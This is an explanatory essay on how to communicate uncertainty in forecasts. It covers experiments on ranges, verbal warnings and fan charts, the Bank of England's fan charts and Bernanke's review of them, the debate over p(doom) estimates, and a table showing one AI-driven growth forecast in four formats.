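If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.15 means there is a 54% chance that a random reader shown the range trusts the number less than a random reader shown the number alone. With no effect, the chance would be 50%. For the verbal warning, it is 65%. Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, since readers have learned that it is less exact than it looked. The range did not detectably harm the reputation of the people who produced it.

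Van der Bles and colleagues compared seven ways of expressing uncertainty about a fall in unemployment. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect on how uncertain the figure seemed. A range without a central figure and the "±" notation both lowered trust, but a central figure followed by a range did not. In an experiment on migration, people hostile to immigration trusted the official figures less than others did, but both groups reacted to the range in the same way. This is encouraging for AI forecasts, because opinion on AI is also divided.

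The effects were smaller outside the laboratory. In October 2019, 1,531 readers of a real BBC article on unemployment answered questions about one of three versions. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" found the figure slightly less certain (an effect of 0.19) than those who saw only "3.9%", but trusted it about as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

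Readers were much worse at noticing how wide a range was. In the second online experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some people and doubled it for others, and found no significant difference in how uncertain the number seemed. People apparently can't tell whether a range is wide without something to compare it with. So a forecaster who thinks AI has made growth harder to predict can't rely on a wider interval to convey this. Printing last decade's interval next to the new one would probably help.

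### Reading words, ranges and charts

Probability words are less precise than numbers. In reports by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90% and "unlikely" means at most 33%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people in 24 countries sentences from these reports and asked what probabilities they thought the words meant. The answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought the answers closer to the intended meaning. Readers may misinterpret "very unlikely" in a report on AI accidents in the same way.

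A numerical range is also ambiguous, because it doesn't show which values within it are most probable. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research in which people's views on climate change or gun laws affected where in a range they thought the true value lay. An AI enthusiast and a sceptic could each think that a growth forecast of 1% to 4% supports their view.

Charts can show where the probability is concentrated. McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), in *Anchors aweigh?*, tested five kinds on the public and experts. Fan charts, in which shaded bands spread out from the present, were best at conveying both the central forecast and the uncertainty. But not everyone finds intervals on a graph helpful. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes focus groups in which women looked at a graph of how much screening reduces breast cancer deaths. A confidence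 interval on the graph confused the less-educated groups and reduced their trust, while the more-educated groups wanted patients to see it.

McMahon and colleagues followed 1,600 people in the UK through four stages of forecasts and outcomes. At first, people's inflation expectations stayed slightly closer to the forecast when they saw a single number than when they saw a fan chart. After the forecast missed, expectations drifted away from it, but much less among those who had seen the fan chart. People also consistently underestimated how uncertain inflation was, and the fan chart made their views more realistic.

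An earlier laboratory experiment by Rholes and Petersen (2020) gave less favourable results. Participants forecast inflation in a simulated economy that responded to their forecasts. Those who saw a density forecast made larger errors, felt less sure and found the central bank less credible than those who saw only a point forecast. The conflict partly reflects different aims. A central bank wants people to expect inflation near its target, and in the simulated economy those expectations help move inflation towards it. Believing in a target for AI progress does not bring it about, so AI forecasts that make readers less sure for good reasons are usually beneficial.

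### Decisions about icy roads

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, psychologists at the University of Washington, tested whether people make better choices when they know how uncertain a forecast is. Participants played the manager of a road maintenance company. Given a forecast of the overnight low temperature, they decided whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Some participants also saw how uncertain the forecast was.

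The best choice depends on that uncertainty. If precaution costs C and prevents a loss L, it is worthwhile when the probability of the event is above

p = C / L

Suppose salting costs $1,000 and icy roads cost $6,000, so salting is worthwhile if the chance of frost is above one in six, or about 17%. A forecast low of 2°C with a typical error of 2 degrees implies a 16% chance of frost, so the manager should not salt. With a typical error of 4 degrees, the same forecast implies a 31% chance, so the manager should salt.

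Participants who saw uncertainty estimates salted roads more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it wasn't. Advice on whether to salt did not improve decisions by itself, but advice combined with uncertainty estimates worked best. Large forecast errors made people less willing to act, but less so when the forecasts had included uncertainty estimates. LeClerc (2014) found in further experiments on rare weather events and climate change, reported in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, that non-experts consistently made better decisions with uncertainty estimates, although the best format depended on the situation.

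Some of this should apply to AI. The threshold rule works for any precaution, so a company could use it as the road manager does, to decide whether to insure against an AI-driven cyberattack. But the road manager learns the outcome the next morning and soon faces another forecast, while a government preparing for rapid AI progress may decide once and wait years for the result. The ranges in AI forecasts are also far wider than those in the trust experiments. METR's interval for one model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and readers might conclude from a range that wide that the forecaster knows nothing. None of the experiments described here used AI forecasts, so they can't show whether readers would.

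The way an AI forecast is framed is likely to affect how people respond to it. LeClerc recounts an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were described in lives saved, 72% preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 people to a gamble with the same expected result. When the same programme was described as 400 certain deaths, 22% chose it. A 10% chance of an AI disaster may likewise sound different from a 90% chance of avoiding one.

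### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England has published fan charts since the 1990s, longer than almost any other institution. The central band, around the most likely path, should contain the outcome 30% of the time, and the whole fan should contain it 90% of the time. The chart does not show how far outside the fan the other 10% of outcomes might fall.

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting methods at its request. Bernanke (2024) explains in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* that staff set the width of the fan chart from the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to 2020. The Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which sets UK interest rates, could then adjust the fan. It rarely changed the width but more often tilted the fan up or down.

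The Bank tilted the fan by joining two halves of different bell curves at the most likely value, or mode. If the lower half has standard deviation σ₁ and the upper half σ₂, then

mean ≈ mode + 0.8 · (σ₂ − σ₁)

If the mode is 2%, σ₁ is 1 point and σ₂ is 1.5 points, the mean is 2.4% and inflation has a 60% chance of being above 2%. A single chart could therefore show that 2% was the most likely rate and that inflation was more likely to be above 2% than below it.

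Bernanke advised the Bank of England to drop its fan charts. He found that the committee's adjustments had little or no explicit basis in data, so the charts looked more precise than they were. The fans for inflation, growth and unemployment did not have to be consistent with one another, although a shock to one usually affects the others. Most of the journalists and investors he interviewed saw little value in the charts. He proposed replacing them with a record of past errors, verbal descriptions of the risks and a few scenarios, each showing what would happen if a key assumption were wrong.

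He also noted that past errors do not reflect changes in the economy's structure or in the shocks that hit it. This would be a serious weakness if AI were making outcomes more variable. If the variance doubled, a 90% fan based on older errors would contain only 76% of outcomes.

The charts' record was better than this criticism might suggest. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found that the inflation fans were fairly well calibrated, though the growth fans were less so. The experiments also count against replacing numbers with words, because verbal warnings reduce trust more than ranges do and readers disagree about what probability words mean. But researchers show participants the chart, whereas Bernanke's interviewees pointed out that the media rarely showed it to the public, so even a chart that people would understand may not reach them.

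The Bank promised to act on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations, but it followed this one only partly. Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* that the Bank would keep fan charts "for now" but base them on past errors alone. It would also describe the balance of risks in words and publish more scenarios. In January 2026 it published its first *Forecast Evaluation Report*, which examines its past forecast errors.

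The war on Iran then led the Bank of England to go further than planned. The April edition of its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) had three scenarios and no central forecast. In the mildest, according to Reuters (2026), inflation would peak at a little over 3.5% at the end of the year. By November the Bank expected inflation of about 5% by the middle of 2027. Readers in April had no official probabilities to help them judge how far to rely on the mild scenario.

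Alan Taylor, a member of the MPC, defended the older approach in a speech that June, *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026). He argued that every scenario departs from some central case, so a bank that publishes only scenarios still has a central forecast but hides it. He made the same point about uncertainty: "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there." Taylor noted that none of the three April paths was the committee's best guess. He suggested adding rough probabilities to scenarios, which would turn them into a distribution.

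In July the Bank of England brought back a central projection, accompanied by two scenarios, and warned that these did not cover every possibility. Other central banks increasingly use scenarios alongside fan charts, according to BIS's *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026).

### Can one number describe the risk of catastrophe?

The probability that AI will kill everyone, often called p(doom), can't be checked against decades of past errors as a central bank's fan chart can. In September 2026 Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times, quoted Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the probability above 10% within the next decade. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but said nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

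Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not rely on such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from 2024 that they republished in 2026, they argue that a probability has no authority without a method behind it. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for evidence. They examine two methods that could supply it:

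- **Past cases.** Car insurers estimate risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and might be off by 20% depending on which drivers they choose. For human extinction by AI, there are no similar cases. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution tell us nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
- **A reliable model.** Scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact because the system is purely physical. No comparable theory exists for AI.

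That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think can't justify costly policies. A government that restricted freely available AI models would impose losses on particular people and companies, and would owe them an explanation they could reasonably accept. Narayanan and Kapoor object that probabilities of extinction look like the output of a tested model when they are closer to guesses. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

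The survey evidence partly supports them, since people's median estimate of extinction risk was far higher when they answered in percentages than in odds. LeClerc describes similar problems with small probabilities in general. People sometimes treat a near-zero chance as zero, but give too much weight to a small chance described to them in a single gamble.

Harford's doubts are more about whether forecasts are useful. He gives the example of a computer manufacturer that carefully forecast the total demand for computing power but not the form it would take. The company could have predicted total demand perfectly and still not have known that customers would want laptops instead of mainframes. He also suspects that trading estimates of p(doom) may be a way to avoid serious discussion of how to regulate AI.

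The main reply is that any choice between acting and waiting implies a probability, even if governments refuse to state it. If they don't state it, nobody can question it. Harford recounts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to demand precise forecasts with deadlines because vague experts were so rarely held to account.

Stating numbers can also expose a disagreement. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock, AI forecasters put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people by 2050 below 5%. Hubinger's estimate is at least twice as high for a worse event within a shorter time. They can't both be well calibrated, and each side can now ask the other for its reasons. The project also forecasts smaller disasters, such as ones that kill a thousand people, and people can check those forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object that success at forecasting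 small accidents is little evidence of skill at forecasting loss of control of a superintelligence.

A rough calculation can also show whether the exact probability matters. Suppose a restriction costs £2 billion, a catastrophe counts as a loss of £10 trillion, and the restriction removes a share r of the risk. It is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe without it is above

p = 2 / (10,000 · r)

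The threshold is 0.2% if r is one tenth and 20% if r is one thousandth. LEAP's median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. With either estimate, the restriction is justified if r is one tenth but not if r is one thousandth, so the government should spend its effort on finding out whether the restriction works.

This doesn't meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a tested method, because r is as hard to estimate as p. But it suggests a more modest use for the numbers. An official can treat "10%" as one person's judgement, ask how that person reached it, and check whether the decision would change at 1%. If it would, the official has learned that the policy depends on a guess, which would be true even if nobody had stated the number.

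### One AI forecast in four formats

The economic survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues is a less extreme example. Economists in the survey forecast average US growth from 2025 to 2029, and a newspaper could report their answers in any of these ways. The last column shows how each version would change if the economists doubled the 14% chance they gave to rapid AI progress.

| Format | Forecast | Change if rapid progress became twice as likely |
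|---|---|---|
| Point | Growth of 2.5% a year | Rises by about 0.1 points |
| Interval | 2.5%, with an 80% chance of 0.7% to 4.6% | Upper end rises by about 0.3 points |
| Distribution with its tails | The same interval, plus a 2% chance of growth above 6% and a 3% chance that the economy shrinks on average | Chance of growth above 6% rises from 1.9% to 3.3% |
| Weighted scenarios | 39% slow AI progress, with growth of 2.0%; 47% moderate, with 2.6%; 14% rapid, with 3.3% | Weight on rapid progress rises from 14% to 28% |

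The tail probabilities assume bell curves with the survey's standard deviations, centred on about 2.5% under slow or moderate progress and 3.5% under rapid progress.

The point forecast is the easiest to remember and to use in a budget, but it leaves out nearly everything else. A reader who followed only this number would barely notice if economists became twice as worried or hopeful about rapid AI.

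The 80% interval shows the size of an ordinary error, and the trust experiments suggest that readers would accept it. It doesn't show how bad or good the remaining 20% of outcomes could be, or that AI has anything to do with them. Readers may also think the interval applies to each year rather than to a five-year average.

An investor or a finance ministry can use the tails to judge how likely the extremes are. In this case the tails are less informative than they look, because the survey capped growth forecasts at 10%. A newspaper that printed the 2% figure should mention the cap.

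The weighted scenarios are the only version that connects growth to AI, so readers can use them to decide which news to watch for. But a reader who took the three growth rates as the full range of outcomes would greatly underestimate the uncertainty. The standard deviation of those rates is only 0.4 points, compared with about 1.5 for the whole distribution, because more than 90% of the variance lies within the scenarios. Adding a range to each scenario would fix this, but the survey collected one only for the rapid-progress scenario.
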